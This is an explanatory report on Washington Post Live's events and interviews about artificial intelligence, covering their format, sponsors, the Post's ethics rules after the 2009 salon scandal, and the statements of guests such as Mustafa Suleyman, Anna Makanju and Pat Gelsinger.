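# Washington Post Live's interviews on artificial intelligence: format, sponsors, statements and policy influence

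## What Washington Post Live is and how its AI sessions are made

Washington Post Live (Post Live) is the events arm of The Washington Post. Post journalists interview officials, executives and other public figures before an audience or over a video link. The newspaper streams the interviews and later publishes recordings. Post Live has covered artificial intelligence since at least May 2016, when the day's programme also included commercial space travel, education and health care, according to a Post events page from that autumn. In 2018 it held a morning event on AI alone. By 2024 the subject filled a whole conference, with guests from OpenAI, Intel, the Senate and the Pentagon's research agency.

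### Origins and organisation

Digiday, a trade publication on media and marketing, reported that Washington Post Live held its first events in 2010. Nieman Lab, Harvard's site on the future of journalism, says it launched in 2011 and was holding 20 to 30 events a year by 2014. Publishers at the time were looking to replace shrinking income from advertising and print sales, and events seemed promising. Digiday reported that The Atlantic, a magazine with a similar operation, earned nearly a fifth of its revenue from events.

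The Post had cancelled a plan for off-the-record dinners with paying sponsors in 2009, and its rules for the events business were strict about what had gone wrong with that plan. When the company appointed Jenny Abramson as general manager of conferences and events, it put her in charge of only the business side. RTTNews' *Washington Post Appoints Jenny Abramson As General Manager Of Conferences And Events* reported that, under the newsroom's guidelines, every event would be on the record and the newsroom would decide its topics and content.

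Post Live has always had an editor as well as a sales staff. An early editor was Mary Jordan, a former co-bureau chief in Tokyo and Mexico City, according to PolitiFact's *Mary Jordan*. A writer for Nieman Lab watched her moderate a programme of more than two hours on older Americans and digital technology, which began with panels and then moved to a one-on-one with the humorist P.J. O'Rourke. Lois Romano later returned from Politico to become editor. Announcing her return, the executive editor Martin Baron called the events business "an extension of our journalism", according to Adweek's *Lois Romano Rejoining the Post As Editor of WaPo Live*. The Post's chief revenue officer, Kevin Gentzel, instead emphasized "scalability". He told Digiday that he wanted a series the company could repeat in other countries under titles such as "India Answers".

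Both descriptions are accurate, and the staff list for a large event shows why. The Post entered its June 2024 AI summit for a Webby, an award for internet work, and Webby Awards' *The Futurist Summit* (2025) credits 32 people. The list starts with an executive producer and an editorial director, followed by producers, technicians, designers and six of the newspaper's reporters, columnists and editors. Marketing and audience staff come near the end, along with a "client partner", a title media companies usually give to someone who looks after advertisers.

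### One interview from start to finish

In early September 2023, Post Live interviewed Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and was then running a start-up, Inflection AI. The session was typical, with one guest and one journalist on video, which makes it a useful example.

The newsroom chooses the subject. How it chooses a particular guest is less clear from outside, but the occasion for Suleyman's interview was clear. His book *The Coming Wave* had come out that week, and senators were about to meet technology executives to discuss AI. Like most Post Live interviewers, Christina Passariello came from the newspaper's own staff, where she was deputy business editor.

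After a short introductory video about Suleyman's company, Passariello welcomed viewers, named the series ("The Path Forward") and congratulated him on the book. She then asked about a dozen questions, moving from the book's argument to the founding of DeepMind, Inflection's chatbot, copyright, regulation and Google. Some were pointed, such as how Suleyman could warn about AI while joining the rush to release it. One came from a viewer, David Ceci of New York, who asked about the film and television writers and actors then on strike. At the end, she directed viewers to WashingtonPostLive.com for the upcoming schedule.

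Washington Post Live's *Transcript* of the interview, which another website has reposted, includes the interruptions and mistakes. The sound broke up twice. Passariello's question about training data cut out halfway through, Suleyman guessed the rest and answered it, and she apologised. When she said he had led AI safety work at Google, he corrected her. An editor would probably have cut most of this, so the transcript looks close to verbatim. It is a better source for quotations than the summaries that sponsors and attendees wrote of other events.

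Online programmes work in much the same way when there are several guests. Viewers go to a short web address at the announced time, and Washington Post Live promised closed captions on everything it streamed. The podcast is released later and can rearrange the material. For example, Washington Post Live's *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins and Open AI's Anna Makanju on the future* (2024) joins two separate interviews from one conference into an episode of just under 54 minutes. Podcast dates are release dates, and a recording can be a week or more older.

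### The half-day summit

A video interview gives one guest the whole programme, while a summit runs a dozen short sessions in a row. The agenda that Washington Post Live (2024) published for 21 March 2024 lists a welcome from the Post's chief technology officer at 9 a.m., then twelve sessions of 15 to 25 minutes before lunch at 1:15 p.m. Three guests shared the 25-minute session on technology for people with disabilities. This leaves little time for follow-up questions, which tend to make long interviews informative.

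The summits also include activities that don't fit in a video interview. Reporters interview each other about their beats. The technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler demonstrated tools for detecting deepfakes, which are convincing fake images and recordings made with AI. Guests can meet the newspaper's writers over lunch. Mozilla (2024), which sponsored the March event, also mentions interactive sessions for the audience.

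Post journalists asked the questions in eleven of the twelve March sessions. In the other, Kathleen Koch, a journalist from outside the newspaper, interviewed a Mozilla executive. That segment was labeled "Content from Mozilla", which means it was sponsored. People using the recordings need the label to tell sponsored segments from the Post's own interviews, because the two look much alike on stage.

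### The AI events, 2018 to 2025

Post Live held "Transformers: Artificial Intelligence" on the morning of 20 March 2018 at the Post's headquarters on K Street in Washington. The Post announced three themes: policy, the future of work, and the effects of AI on society. An attendee's account from IEEE-USA, the American branch of the engineers' association IEEE, lists the guests. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, spoke about Congress. The other guests included executives from Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Thomson Reuters, and NASA's chief technologist. The ethics discussion included Jack Clark of OpenAI, then a small research laboratory; Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI; and the computer scientist Milind Tambe.

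The Suleyman interview belongs to the next phase, which followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, Washington Post Live covered AI in "The Path Forward", a general interview series, without needing a special event for the subject.

The programme was busiest in 2024. On 6 February Washington Post Live (2024) streamed a discussion of how governments might regulate AI, with US Representatives Don Beyer and Marcus Molinaro, the White House cyber adviser Anne Neuberger, and Neal Khosla, who ran the health company Curai. On 12 March Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament, and Ginni Rometty, a former chief executive of IBM, discussed the same question in another online session.

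The Post held "The Futurist Summit: The New Age of Tech" nine days later, again at its headquarters. AI was the largest theme but not the only one. The guests included Stefanie Tompkins, the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency; Anna Makanju, who was in charge of global affairs at OpenAI; and Pat Gelsinger, the head of the chipmaker Intel. Todd Young returned six years after his first appearance, this time with the Democrat Mark Warner. Other guests included a trade union technologist, a drone manufacturer, a venture capitalist and an executive of the National Football League.

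"The Futurist Summit: The Age of AI" followed in the same building on the afternoon of 13 June. Here AI was the subject of every session. Washington Post Live (2024) arranged them in three blocks, on new uses of the technology, on international competition and elections, and on safety and security:

- The first block had the investor Reid Hoffman, accompanied by an AI-generated double of himself, and two specialists in medical research. Two Post reporters tried out AI tools for office work.
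- Kai-Fu Lee, head of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, and the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa spoke in the second, which also had a reporters' roundtable on the countries competing to lead in AI.
- In the third, the columnist David Ignatius interviewed the retired general Mark Milley and then Jen Easterly, who directed the federal cybersecurity agency CISA.

Sponsors supplied two further sessions, with speakers from Nasdaq and IBM. Post Live built the June web pages from the March ones without removing the old content, so they still include the March Mozilla segment and March speakers such as the venture capitalist Hemant Taneja and the drone maker Adam Bry. Readers relying on the June pages could wrongly conclude that these people spoke at the summit.

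The year's third summit, on 5 December, moved to New York and focused more on business. Washington Post Live's *Tech leaders on next phase of the artificial intelligence revolution* (2024) lists Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir; Cristóbal Valenzuela, chief executive of Runway, which makes AI video tools; and a group of economists. They discussed AI's effect on companies and America's technological standing.

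In 2025 AI spread into Post Live's other subjects, especially health. The dated episode list for the *Washington Post Live* podcast has twenty episodes from 14 March to 19 December 2025, and five have AI in the title. The Post released one on AI in medicine on 12 September and another on cancer care a week later. The guests on the second were the heads of Isomorphic Labs and Noetik, companies that use AI to look for new drugs, according to the episode descriptions in another podcast directory. A session on AI in sport took place on 9 December and appeared on the podcast ten days later.

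The other two episodes came from the Global AI Summit of 23 September 2025, the Post's first conference under that name. It ran for two hours in the afternoon at Nasdaq's headquarters in New York. According to UMBC's *Washington Post Global AI Summit* (2025), a notice from a Maryland university, anyone could attend free, in person or online, and the themes were the economy, work, education, health and "humanity". The guest list was more international than before. Maryland Today's *‘Make AI a Force That Is Uplifting for All,’ UMD Leaders Urge* (2025) names Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, James Manyika of Google, Hoffman again, and Paolo Benanti, a priest who advises the Vatican on AI. Maryland Today's *UMD to Serve as Presenting Sponsor of Washington Post’s Global AI Summit* had also announced a speaker from the United Nations. Maryland Today, the news service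 of the University of Maryland, which sponsored the event, put the combined audience in the hall and online in the thousands but gave no exact count.

### Status in 2026

In mid-2026, the newest episode in both podcast directories was still the sports episode of 19 December 2025. Pauses are not unusual for this feed, which published nothing for eleven weeks in the summer of 2025, but by July 2026 this one had lasted more than six months. No Post Live event from 2026 has been found, nor any announcement from the Post about its plans for the operation.

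WHYY's *Washington Post says one-third of its staff...* (2026) reported that the Post began laying off a third of its staff on 4 February 2026, a proportion that a company representative confirmed. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the figure at nearly 30 percent and counts more than 300 journalists among those laid off. Folkenflik's *Bezos cuts one-third of Washington Post workforce* (2026) reported that the executive editor, Matt Murray, called the cuts "a strategic reset" that the paper needed to compete in the era of AI. Murray closed the sports desk and the books section and suspended Post Reports, the paper's best-known podcast. Neither report mentions Post Live.

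The cuts still affected Post Live indirectly, because it depends on the newsroom for its interviewers. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) lists Eva Dou, a technology policy reporter who sat on the reporters' roundtable at the June 2024 summit, among those who lost their jobs. The Post continued cutting costs into the autumn. In October, Katz (2026) reported in *Washington Post to Lay Off 118 Workers in Printing Plant Relocation* that the Post was closing its printing plant in Virginia.

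The end of the podcast doesn't prove that Post Live has closed, because the events can go on without it and a company that has just suspended its main podcast might well drop a smaller one. In June 2026, a recruitment site carried a Washington Post advertisement for a *Senior Events Producer* to plan "high-profile live programs and summits", which suggests that the events may be continuing. However, the advertisement has no date, so the Post may have written it before the layoffs.

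## Who pays for the events and what sponsors receive

Companies, an industry foundation and a university have sponsored Post Live's AI events. At every event whose sponsor is known, someone from the sponsoring organisation spoke on stage. The rules meant to keep these appearances separate from the Post's journalism date from a scandal over dinners it planned in 2009.

### The 2009 dinners and the rules that followed

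In the summer of 2009, the Post sent fliers seeking sponsors for "salons" at the home of its publisher, Katharine Weymouth. One dinner cost $25,000 and a series of eleven cost $250,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Washington Post cancels ‘salon’ plans after uproar* reported that sponsors could bring their chief executives to meet Obama administration officials and members of Congress, with Post journalists present. The dinners would be off the record, and the fliers promised that the journalists would be "nonconfrontational".

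Representative Jim Cooper and Senator Olympia Snowe did not know that the dinners might earn the newspaper money. Weymouth's office had invited them by personal email without mentioning it. Cooper accepted, expecting a quiet exchange of ideas about health care, while Snowe declined. Weymouth cancelled the series after Politico obtained a flier from a health care lobbyist and published the story.

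Weymouth said the marketing department had written the flier without showing it to her or the newsroom. However, she and the executive editor, Marcus Brauchli, knew the dinners would bring in revenue. A Post spokeswoman said they had expected at least two sponsors for each dinner, whereas the flier set a maximum of two. Brauchli said at first that he hadn't known the Post was selling the dinners as off the record. The Daily Beast's *Post's Ethics Still in Question* reported that The New York Times later corrected its story on this point, after receiving a letter Brauchli had written to Charles Pelton. Pelton, the general manager who devised the promotion, had by then lost his job.

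New guidelines followed about six months after the scandal. A senior editor, Milton Coleman, led the review with a company lawyer, and explained that the Post did not want to look as if it took money for secret dealings, according to iMediaEthics' *Washington Post Issues Guidelines to Prevent another 'Salon-Gate'*. Benton Institute's *Washington Post sets policy for newsroom participation in sponsored events* summarises the main rules:

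- Post journalists take part in sponsored events with newsmakers only if the proceedings are on the record.
- Sponsors do not determine the content or structure of an event.
- Reporters can give advice on possible guests but should not invite them personally.
- As a "general rule", newsroom staff take part only when an event has several sponsors.

The last rule exists because a single sponsor can make the Post appear to promote that sponsor's interests, especially when the sponsor has a financial or political stake in the topic. The executive editor can make exceptions, for example when a company pays for a conference on a subject far removed from its business.

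iMediaEthics called the guidelines a good first step but pointed out that the dinners had broken the Post's existing ethics rules too. It isn't clear whether the 2010 wording is still in force. In January 2017 the Post was still describing its events as on the record, open to all media and supported by multiple sponsors. A later job advertisement from The Washington Post lists "curated dinners" among Post Live's formats, without saying whether sponsors pay for them or whether guests speak on the record.

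### What a sponsor can get

A sponsor's most basic benefit is credit. Its logo goes on the event page, and its name may also go on the recording. For example, four Post journalists discussed AI and elections in a March 2024 panel. Washington Post Live's recording of it opens with an announcement that the summit "is presented by Mozilla", although Mozilla had no part in the panel.

A sponsor may also make opening remarks. In December 2016, Tony Allen of Bank of America spoke for about 90 seconds before a Post reporter interviewed the politician Newt Gingrich. Allen praised the bank's partnership with the Post and then the bank itself, including the proportion of women among its employees. Such remarks are easy to tell apart from an interview because the sponsor's representative is alone and is clearly speaking for the company.

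Podcast advertising is separate from event sponsorship. Washington Post Live's *Microsoft's Jared Spataro and OSU's Ayanna Howard* (2024), an episode about AI at work, begins with an advertisement for Intel's "AI PCs built for business". Only a short station announcement separates the advertisement from the interview, which is also about AI products. The Post had interviewed Intel's chief executive at its summit a week earlier, but that doesn't show that Intel bought the interview. Podcast advertisements can change after release, so some listeners may have heard a different one.

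Sponsors can also use the event for their own publicity. Mozilla's *6 takeaways from The Washington Post Futurist Tech Summit in D.C* lists Mozilla's "push for trustworthy AI" among the six highlights, alongside OpenAI's election plans and the senators' views on TikTok. It also calls the journalist who interviewed Mozilla's executive "The Washington Post's Kathleen Koch", although the Post's own agenda describes Koch only as "Journalist". Readers of Mozilla's article would reasonably, but wrongly, think that the newsroom had chosen to interview the company. Digiday's *Washington Post eyes national scale for its events business* reported a Post Live plan to go further by letting brands sponsor video coverage of events through the newspaper's custom content service.

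The most valuable benefit is probably a session of the sponsor's own. The Post describes what it sells in less restrained language than it uses in its ethics guidelines. In *AdBook 2015* (2015), a guide for advertisers, the Post tells sponsors that they "take the reins in thought leadership" and "drive conversations". In *Partnerships Lead, WP Live*, an undated advertisement for a sales job, it seeks someone to "develop and shape programming that meets client objectives" and to sell "executive visibility" to public relations agencies.

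The Post appears to have separate staff for booking news speakers and for sales. The Washington Post's *Senior Editorial Producer*, another undated job advertisement, describes a producer with seven to ten years in a professional newsroom who books "news speakers" and reports to the executive producer. But the sales role includes developing series that are "both newsworthy and of interest to brands", so sales staff have some part in deciding what Post Live covers, even if they never choose a guest for a newsroom interview.

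### The sponsored segments on AI

Sponsored segments took up 30 of the 210 minutes on Washington Post Live's agenda for the summit of 13 June 2024, or about 14%. The programme was scheduled from 2 p.m. to 5:30 p.m., with Nasdaq's segment from 2:50 to 3:05 and IBM's from 4:15 to 4:30. These were two of the ten sessions after the opening remarks. Each sponsor had as much time as Kai-Fu Lee and half as much as General Milley.

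Koch interviewed John Zecca, Nasdaq's chief legal, risk and regulatory officer. They were to discuss how Nasdaq uses AI and "the principles for balanced and effective AI regulation". Nasdaq sells products that use AI, so it has a direct interest in how governments regulate the technology. The segment came between a columnist's interview with two medical researchers and a demonstration by two Post reporters.

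IBM used its segment, "The Future of AI is Open", to make a more specific argument. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, was to explain how open innovation promotes safety, encourages competition and protects security. Her partner in the conversation was Rebecca Finlay, the head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that IBM and other technology companies founded in 2016. Critics of open release dispute the safety claim because developers can't withdraw a model once other people have copied it, but the agenda lists no one to argue their side.

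The sponsor's segment opened the block called "Balancing Innovation & Safety", which the Post introduced as an examination of trust and safety in the deployment of AI. The newsroom's two interviews in that block were about warfare and cybersecurity, so the sponsor's segment was the only one in the block about how companies should develop and release AI in general.

The Post labeled both segments, but not very prominently. In the text of the agenda, the words "Content from Nasdaq" and "Content from IBM" appear only in the list of speakers at the end, not beside the sessions. A logo may have marked the sessions on the original page or on stage.

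The sponsors known for the series' main AI events are as follows:

| Event | Known sponsor | Sponsor's speaker and subject | Interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2018 | Software.org | Victoria Espinel, on bias in AI | Tammy Haddad, White House Correspondents Insider |
| 26 October 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 6 February 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 12 March 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
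| 21 March 2024 | Mozilla | Linda Griffin, on trust in AI and policy | Kathleen Koch, journalist |
| 13 June 2024 | Nasdaq | John Zecca, on AI in finance and regulation | Kathleen Koch, journalist |
| 13 June 2024 | IBM | Christina Montgomery, on open AI and safety | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI |
| 5 December 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 23 September 2025 | University of Maryland | Darryll Pines and Hal Daumé III, on AI and higher education | Luiza Savage, WP Intelligence |

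The October 2023 event was an earlier AI summit at the newspaper's headquarters (Washington Post Live, 2023). The page for February 2024 includes a segment from the mapping company Esri on conservation and growth, but that text probably comes from an older event. The list for June may also be incomplete, since the page has a "Presenting Sponsors" heading but doesn't name them in the text.

Mozilla's segment in March 2024 took up 15 minutes of a four-and-a-quarter-hour programme, or about 6%. Sponsors had more than twice that share in June. In 2018 the sponsor was Software.org, a foundation set up by the software industry's trade association, BSA. The foundation's own account, *Washington Post Transformers*, reports that its president, Espinel, discussed how to build AI without bias and use it to remove bias. The foundation released a primer alongside the event that covered the technology's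 benefits and "smarter policies".

In all these cases someone from outside the newspaper asked the questions, which was probably deliberate. Kelly McBride, an ethics specialist at the Poynter Institute, said in Digiday's *How publishers navigate the ethics of live events* that sponsors can seem to be getting special access to reporters, and "then, people think the news is for sale". An outside interviewer avoids that appearance of special access and lets the Post give a sponsor a session without asking its own reporters to take part.

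### The University of Maryland and the single-sponsor rule

At the Global AI Summit of 2025, by contrast, the interviewer came from the Post itself. University of Maryland's *'Make AI a Force That Is Uplifting for All'* reports that Savage, who interviewed the university's president and the director of its AI institute, was editorial director of WP Intelligence, a Post service for professionals. Maryland Today had announced the conversation and the sponsorship in the same article before the event. Neither of the university's articles mentions a "Content from" label.

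The interview gave the university, its sponsor, good publicity. Pines described a free AI certificate from the university's business school, which had drawn 30,000 registrations in four months, and mentioned a ranking that put Maryland first for computer science degrees. The university was about to begin a month of events promoting its AI work. It does not sell AI models, so its interest in regulation is less direct than IBM's, but it competes for students and research money in AI.

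Washington Post Live's *Conversations from The Washington Post’s inaugural Global AI Summit* (2025) credits only the University of Maryland as a sponsor, which appears to conflict with the general rule that events have several sponsors. The executive editor may have granted an exception, though the university has an AI institute and is therefore connected to the subject. The Post may also have changed the rule. Another supporter may have gone uncredited, since the summit took place at the headquarters of Nasdaq, a sponsor the year before, but it isn't known whether Nasdaq charged for the space. The 2010 rule also may not have applied, because it covers newsroom staff and the main interviewer, David Ignatius, is a columnist.

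Other publishers had different rules for sponsors when Digiday compared them in the mid-2010s. TechCrunch allowed sponsors a booth but no place in the programme, and The New Yorker kept them out of its festival altogether. At The New York Times, a sponsor could join a panel only if the editors chose it independently. Fortune did not sell speaking roles, but its editors invited AT&T's chief executive to speak at a conference that AT&T was sponsoring.

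The Atlantic had the most detailed rules. An underwriter could join a panel if it had no economic interest in the outcome, or if the panel included an opposing view. IBM's segment would probably have met neither condition. At the time, the Post let sponsors make introductory remarks and let editors invite them onto panels if they were newsmakers. The later "Content from" segments are closer to Digiday's practice of giving sponsors their own sessions.

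### The dispute over Bank of America

The Post's most detailed public defence of its sponsorships concerned Bank of America, Post Live's lead sponsor. In January 2017, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Bank of America The Washington Post and the Wall* criticised the relationship. Russell Mokhiber, who edits the legal weekly, had asked the Post how much the bank paid and what it received in return. The Post refused to disclose the amount, and it removed the bank's logo from the Post Live home page after the questions began.

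Mokhiber reviewed about a hundred events since 2010 and found none on the regulation of Wall Street, corporate crime enforcement, consumer protection or environmental protection. He also criticised a health care session sponsored by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline and the insurer UnitedHealth. He said that the Post invited nobody who supported single-payer health insurance, and that a GlaxoSmithKline representative argued there for a market-based system.

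Kris Coratti Kelly, a Post spokesperson, replied that sponsors "do not have any say in the topic". When Mokhiber asked about the missing subjects, she said that the newsroom had written extensively about accusations of corporate crime. This was a fair defence of the newspaper, but it did not explain the choice of events.

Mokhiber's article is openly hostile and gives no evidence that Bank of America suggested or blocked a topic. The Post's reply could be entirely true. But money can affect a programme without anyone giving instructions, because organisers looking for sponsors have a reason to favour subjects that sponsors like. That would leave some subjects out, but so would editors' lack of interest in them.

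The AI programmes look better on this measure, and their sponsors did not keep out every awkward subject. Guests included Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute and a technology specialist from the AFL-CIO trade union federation, as well as Maria Ressa, who was there to discuss AI and democracy.

### The Post's own interests in AI

Jeff Bezos, the newspaper's owner, has a larger stake in AI than any of these sponsors has in Post Live. He founded Amazon and remains one of its largest shareholders. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and it sells computing power to AI developers. Bezos has written that he is "not an ideal owner" when it comes to the appearance of conflict.

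Newspapers usually disclose such conflicts to readers. Folkenflik (2025), in *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure*, found that the Post's reporters still did so routinely but that its editorials had failed to three times in two weeks. One editorial supported small nuclear reactors, a year after Amazon bought a stake in a company developing them to power its data centres. Another urged Washington to approve self-driving cars more quickly, less than three weeks after Amazon's self-driving car company named the city as its next market. The third defended President Trump's White House ballroom, to which Amazon had contributed. The Post added a disclosure there after a journalism professor asked about it.

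These editorials are a reason to check whether Post Live's interviewers mention Amazon when it is relevant, but different staff produce the interviews, so the editorials aren't evidence about them. Many of the AI executives Post Live interviewed came from Amazon's competitors, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it seems unlikely that Bezos uses the events to help Amazon.

The Post also has a direct commercial agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) announced on 22 April 2025 that ChatGPT would show summaries, quotations and links from the Post's reporting in response to relevant questions. OpenAI already had similar partnerships with more than 20 publishers. Digiday noted that the announcement covers the display of articles, while OpenAI's earlier deals with Axel Springer and Time also covered training its models. The announcement gives no price.

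Engadget's *The Washington Post partners with OpenAI to bring its content to ChatGPT* called the agreement unsurprising given Bezos's new direction for the opinion section and Amazon's investments in AI. This reasoning is weak, because the AI developer Amazon had backed most heavily at the time was Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. The agreement does give the Post its own reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, and interviewers should disclose the agreement when questioning OpenAI executives. But it can't explain the invitation to Anna Makanju, who spoke for OpenAI at the March 2024 summit, 13 months before the agreement was announced. OpenAI was also not among the organisations that Maryland Today listed as sending speakers to the 2025 summit, five months after the agreement.

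## What AI executives and investors said

The fullest record of an AI executive on Post Live is the transcript of Mustafa Suleyman's September 2023 interview. For most of the other executives and investors, the evidence is a news report or the Post's short episode summary, which lists the topics and sometimes quotes a phrase but leaves out the questions.

### Mustafa Suleyman, September 2023

Suleyman was promoting a book about the dangers of AI and a chatbot called Pi that week. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, described the book as "somewhat frightening" when it released a podcast interview with him, Goldsmith and Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023), on 5 September. But when Christina Passariello asked him on Post Live about the "existential risks" in his book, he talked about trains and aircraft, which people had feared at first and then learned to control. He said in The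 Washington Post's *The Path Forward* that it was time to "quell the alarm a little bit" because people had got "a little bit ahead of their skis".

His main example was aviation. Flight recorders capture what goes wrong, competing companies learn from the findings, and regulators have spent six or seven decades writing rules. This is a good argument for reporting AI accidents but a weaker answer to the question about existential risk, since learning from crashes works only if society can survive each one. Passariello tried again, asking whether a particular launch or incident had first alarmed him. He named none, but said that DeepMind's founders had thought about safety from the start, and that an AI rewriting its own code without supervision could do serious harm in "the very, very long term".

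Most directly, she asked Suleyman how he could be "ringing the alarm" while taking part in "this arms race". "I don't see it as an arms race," he replied. He called it "the natural development of science and technology" and said that millions of people would be building these models anyway. That may explain why one company's restraint wouldn't stop AI, but not why Inflection had to hurry. "Race" seems a fair word if competition sets the pace, and Suleyman later said that Google had moved slowly partly because it "didn't feel threatened", and that the new chatbots now undermined its search business.

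In the same answer he said that AI could become good at teaching someone to make a bomb or a biological weapon. He added that some of the big laboratories had "already seen evidence of this" and had reported it to government agencies. This was probably his most newsworthy statement, but Passariello next asked what made Pi different from ChatGPT, so viewers never learned which laboratories he meant or how much help the models had given.

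Suleyman was especially worried about open-source models, which anyone can download and change. He estimated that they were 12 to 18 months behind the largest laboratories' models, and doubted that open-source developers would fix dangerous weaknesses as quickly. The gap has since narrowed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasons through problems step by step, four months after OpenAI previewed its first model of that kind. A shorter gap strengthens his concern, because it leaves less time to find the dangers of a new capability before it is freely available.

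Other claims went unchallenged. He said the computing power used to train these models had grown tenfold every year for a decade, which would be a ten-billion-fold increase. Passariello repeated the figure over a bad connection and didn't ask where it came from. He also said that none of the known jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a chatbot's rules, worked on Pi, and he invited viewers to test it. He took this as a sign that models become "safer and more controllable" as they get bigger. But an ordinary user's failure to break a chatbot is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do, and results from one company's chatbot can't support a claim about large models in general.

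Passariello asked Suleyman whether developers should compensate publishers and film companies for training AI on their work. He made an exception for copyrighted books and films, but said that by default, if something is on the open web, "anybody can use it for any purpose". That is wrong as a description of the law, because publishing an article online does not give up its copyright. Passariello, whose employer is a publisher, said "That's interesting" and moved on to a viewer's question. Suleyman made much the same claim at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2024, calling such material "freeware", and was widely criticized for it.

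Suleyman said developers should disclose what data they had used, and independent regulators should test whether a model coaches people to break the law or incites violence. He said companies had a commercial reason to avoid such harm, but that this was "never going to be enough". Passariello then asked whether Google had appropriate safeguards, and mentioned Timnit Gebru and Blake Lemoine, who had raised concerns about AI while working there. Suleyman criticised Google's bureaucracy and its dependence on advertising, but did not say whether its safeguards were adequate before time ran out.

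An interviewer on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, pressed Suleyman harder that year about a tension between two of his forecasts. He thought an AI might pass his "Modern Turing Test", which involves making a million dollars, within two years, but he had also said that slowing AI down might not be necessary for another ten. Suleyman explained that the two-year forecast assumed some human help, such as registering a company and managing its bank account. Passariello could have questioned his "very, very long term" in the same way.

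Suleyman left Inflection for Microsoft in March 2024, six months after the Post interview, and most of the start-up's staff went with him. He became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, though he had told Passariello that someone needed to hold the "centralized power" of such large companies accountable. In 2023 he had compared AI to earlier tools and described Pi as a future "chief of staff", but by the time of Masters of Scale's *Is AI a new species?* he was using the metaphor of a "new digital species". According to a later Fortune headline, he predicted that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months. When he announced a Microsoft team in November 2025 to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", he again rejected the idea of a race.

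### OpenAI and Intel, March 2024

Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, appeared at the summit on 21 March 2024. Washington Post Live assigned the interview to Cat Zakrzewski, who covered technology policy. About four billion people were voting that year, and Makanju said OpenAI was working to keep anyone from using its tools to deceive them. Mozilla, the event's sponsor, quoted her as calling this "a whole of society issue". She distinguished between generating fake content and distributing it, and pointed to an agreement that OpenAI had reached with social media and AI companies at the Munich Security Conference.

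The distinction is useful, because a fake does little harm until it spreads. It also gives other companies part of the responsibility. Three hours later, Washington Post Live recorded Zakrzewski saying on the reporters' panel about elections that technology companies had cut the teams responsible for fighting disinformation. Her colleague Pranshu Verma wondered whether companies could keep their promises to stop people from making political propaganda with their tools. Both points were worth raising with Makanju, but neither Mozilla's account nor the Post's news report shows whether Zakrzewski did so. In October 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations that year, but outsiders had no way to know how many it had missed.

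Makanju also spoke about computer chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been talking to investors in the United Arab Emirates about producing them. *Intel CEO says Biden wants chip factories bigger and sooner* (2024), the Post's news report on the summit, quotes her as saying that OpenAI was talking to "lots of people" but would "always stay close to the U.S. government on this". She expected demand for chips to "skyrocket" and doubted that supply would keep up. Emirati investment followed in January 2025, when MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, became one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project.

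The Washington Post's *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins and Open AI's Anna Makanju* (2024) also lists regulation among Makanju's subjects, but neither report of the event quotes her on it. She still held the same job in October 2025, when she told Bovell (2025), in *AI Is Moving Faster Than Governments Can Think*, that AI would not benefit humanity by default and that unequal access was an urgent problem.

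Lori Montgomery, the Post's business editor, interviewed Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, the day after the Biden administration announced that Intel would receive $8.5 billion in grants and $11 billion in loans to make more chips in the United States. Gelsinger called the support for chipmakers "the most important piece of industrial policy since World War II". "He wants it bigger, he wants it sooner," he said of President Biden, adding in The Washington Post's *Sen. Mark Warner, Sen. Todd Young, and Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger* (2024) that his own manufacturing goals were "higher" than the president's.

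Intel's factory in Ohio was an awkward subject because the company had first expected to open it in 2025, but had told state officials that month that it would open in 2027 or later. Gelsinger insisted that this was still "within the range" and pointed to the thousands of construction workers on the site. He hoped to make chips there for OpenAI. He spoke frankly about Intel's decline, but blamed it on "multiple generations of nontechnical leaders" who came before him.

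The government cut Intel's grant to just under $7.9 billion in November 2024, and Gelsinger left the company days later after losing the board's confidence. In February 2025 Intel postponed the Ohio opening to 2030 or 2031. That August the Trump administration converted the remaining grants into a stake of about 10% in Intel. By 2026, when More Than Moore published *An Interview with Pat Gelsinger*, he was investing in start-ups.

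He gave this interview after Intel had won the subsidy, but he had also appeared on Post Live while Congress was considering it. In that earlier interview, Zakrzewski asked him about chip shortages and the legislation that later produced the grants, and Intel published its own guide to the conversation. Intel had also supplied a sponsored segment at Post Live's AI summit in October 2023.

### Hoffman, Lee and Taylor, June 2024

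Reid Hoffman opened the summit of 13 June 2024 in a 25-minute session with Josh Tyrangiel, The Washington Post's AI columnist (The Washington Post, 2024). According to the newspaper's summary, Hoffman discussed the risks and possibilities of the next decade and predicted that everyone could have an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Suleyman had promised Passariello nearly the same thing nine months earlier. The similarity is not surprising, since the two men had founded Inflection together and Hoffman sat on the board of Microsoft, Suleyman's new employer. Agents became an ordinary product over the following two years, though neither man's company led the way.

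Yun-Hee Kim, a technology editor, interviewed Kai-Fu Lee for 15 minutes. Lee hoped that his company, 01.AI, would create "China's ChatGPT moment", a product that would make AI popular there as ChatGPT had in the West. DeepSeek did so seven months later. Post Reports' *Is China winning the AI race?* (2025) describes American share prices plummeting after DeepSeek showed that it "could do more with less". By then 01.AI was giving up on training the largest models, and it later sold businesses products built on DeepSeek's models.

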